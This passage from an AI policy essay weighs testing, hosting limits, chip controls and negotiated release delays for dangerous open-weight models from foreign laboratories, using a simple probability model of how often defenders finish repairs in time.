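CNAS and *Regulate, Don't Ban* both call for testing, but they disagree about what to test. CNAS's tests would include whether a model agrees with Chinese Communist Party positions, and CNAS expects that no Chinese model would come close to passing. *Regulate, Don't Ban* would test for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and would admit any Chinese model that passed. The narrower test seems better suited to preventing misuse, because other governments, including China's, could accept it. It would leave users to deal with political bias themselves.

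Gomes objects to restrictions more generally, arguing that they push people towards tools that nobody oversees. The paper cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. The survey shows that some people evade bans, but not whether the bans reduced overall use, which matters more if the aim is to prevent harm.

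### Thirty days before a dangerous release

Suppose the American government learns that a foreign laboratory will publish a model in 30 days, and that the model is very good at breaking into common software. That would be generous notice, since Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only eleven days before it published the weights, according to Sharma. If the laboratory's own government does nothing, the six controls could do the following.

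| Control | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Testing through the laboratory's online service, if it has one, but no power to delay | Testing of the weights, to tell defenders what to expect |
| Limits on contributors | Nothing, because the model already exists | Possibly a slower successor, if closed developers block distillation |
| Withdrawal of hosting | Instructions to American sites and cloud companies | Fewer casual users |
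| Chips and remote computing | Nothing, because publishing a file takes no advanced chips | Limits on large-scale use |
| Ban on use at home | A purchasing rule for government agencies | Fewer American products that contain the model |
| Licence terms | A request to the laboratory | A threat of lawsuits against large companies |

Threats might work better than any of these if the laboratory depends on American customers or suppliers. But the Entity List is a doubtful threat, because BIS has already listed Z.ai and the company still publishes some of the strongest open models.

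Testing could be quick. According to CNAS, Commerce's AI testing centre examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the department failed to publish the results for months. A general ban would take too long. Commerce took about ten months to go from its first public notice on connected cars to a final rule.

The best use of the 30 days is therefore to repair software. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a period in which selected defenders can use a dangerous model before everyone else. The period gives them a real head start only if they finish their repairs before publication and before serious attackers get a similar model some other way. Under Commey's assumptions, the probability of this is

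P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where τ is the length of the period in years, μ is 1 divided by the defenders' average repair time, and λ is 1 divided by the average time attackers need to find a substitute. Commey's illustrative value for λ is 0.95, or a little over a year on average. With 30 days' notice, the results are:

| Average repair time | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 97% |
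| 30 days | 61% |
| 90 days | 27% |

If attackers found substitutes twice as fast, the middle figure would fall only to 59%. In such a short period, the speed of repairs matters far more than the attackers' other options. But the figures describe one typical defender, and many hospitals and small firms take months to install a fix.

Commey assumes that the defenders have the model, which a foreign laboratory might refuse to share. American defenders may not need it, because the best closed models are months ahead of open ones in hacking. They could look for the same flaws with a closed model if its developer relaxed the safeguards that hindered Hugging Face.

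Much more is possible if the laboratory's own government agrees to act, because it can order the laboratory to delay the release. China's interim registration rule lets Beijing do this if the model uses a listed technology. For a defender who takes 30 days on average to make repairs, extending the delay from 30 days to 90 would raise the chance of finishing in time from 61% to 89%. The laboratory could also give the weights to testers and defenders in both countries, or try to remove some of the dangerous skill. The delay would probably help more than the removal, since Moonshot's similar cuts to K3.1 Pro had only a modest effect. Once the weights are public, the other government can help only modestly, such as by removing copies from its own websites and tracing attackers in its territory.

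A longer delay is not always better. Commey finds that the best policy can be anything from permanent restriction to immediate release, depending on the assumptions. In Commey's illustrative case, after a model has been withheld for a year, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of having found a substitute, compared with 50% for ordinary defenders. Withholding works best against amateurs, who have hardly any other way to get such a model.

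An agreement would also require a lot of trust. During the delay, the laboratory's own government could use the model for spying. The United States would want its defenders to have access from the first day, and Beijing might see that as handing over valuable Chinese technology.

The delay would help little if another laboratory published a similar model in the meantime. The Chinese government could restrain most of the leading open developers, but the US government would have to restrain the American ones. MacCarthy suggests making access to the American market depend on passing safety tests, which would give Chinese companies a reason to cooperate. He argues that the United States weakens its bargaining position by exempting open models from its review.
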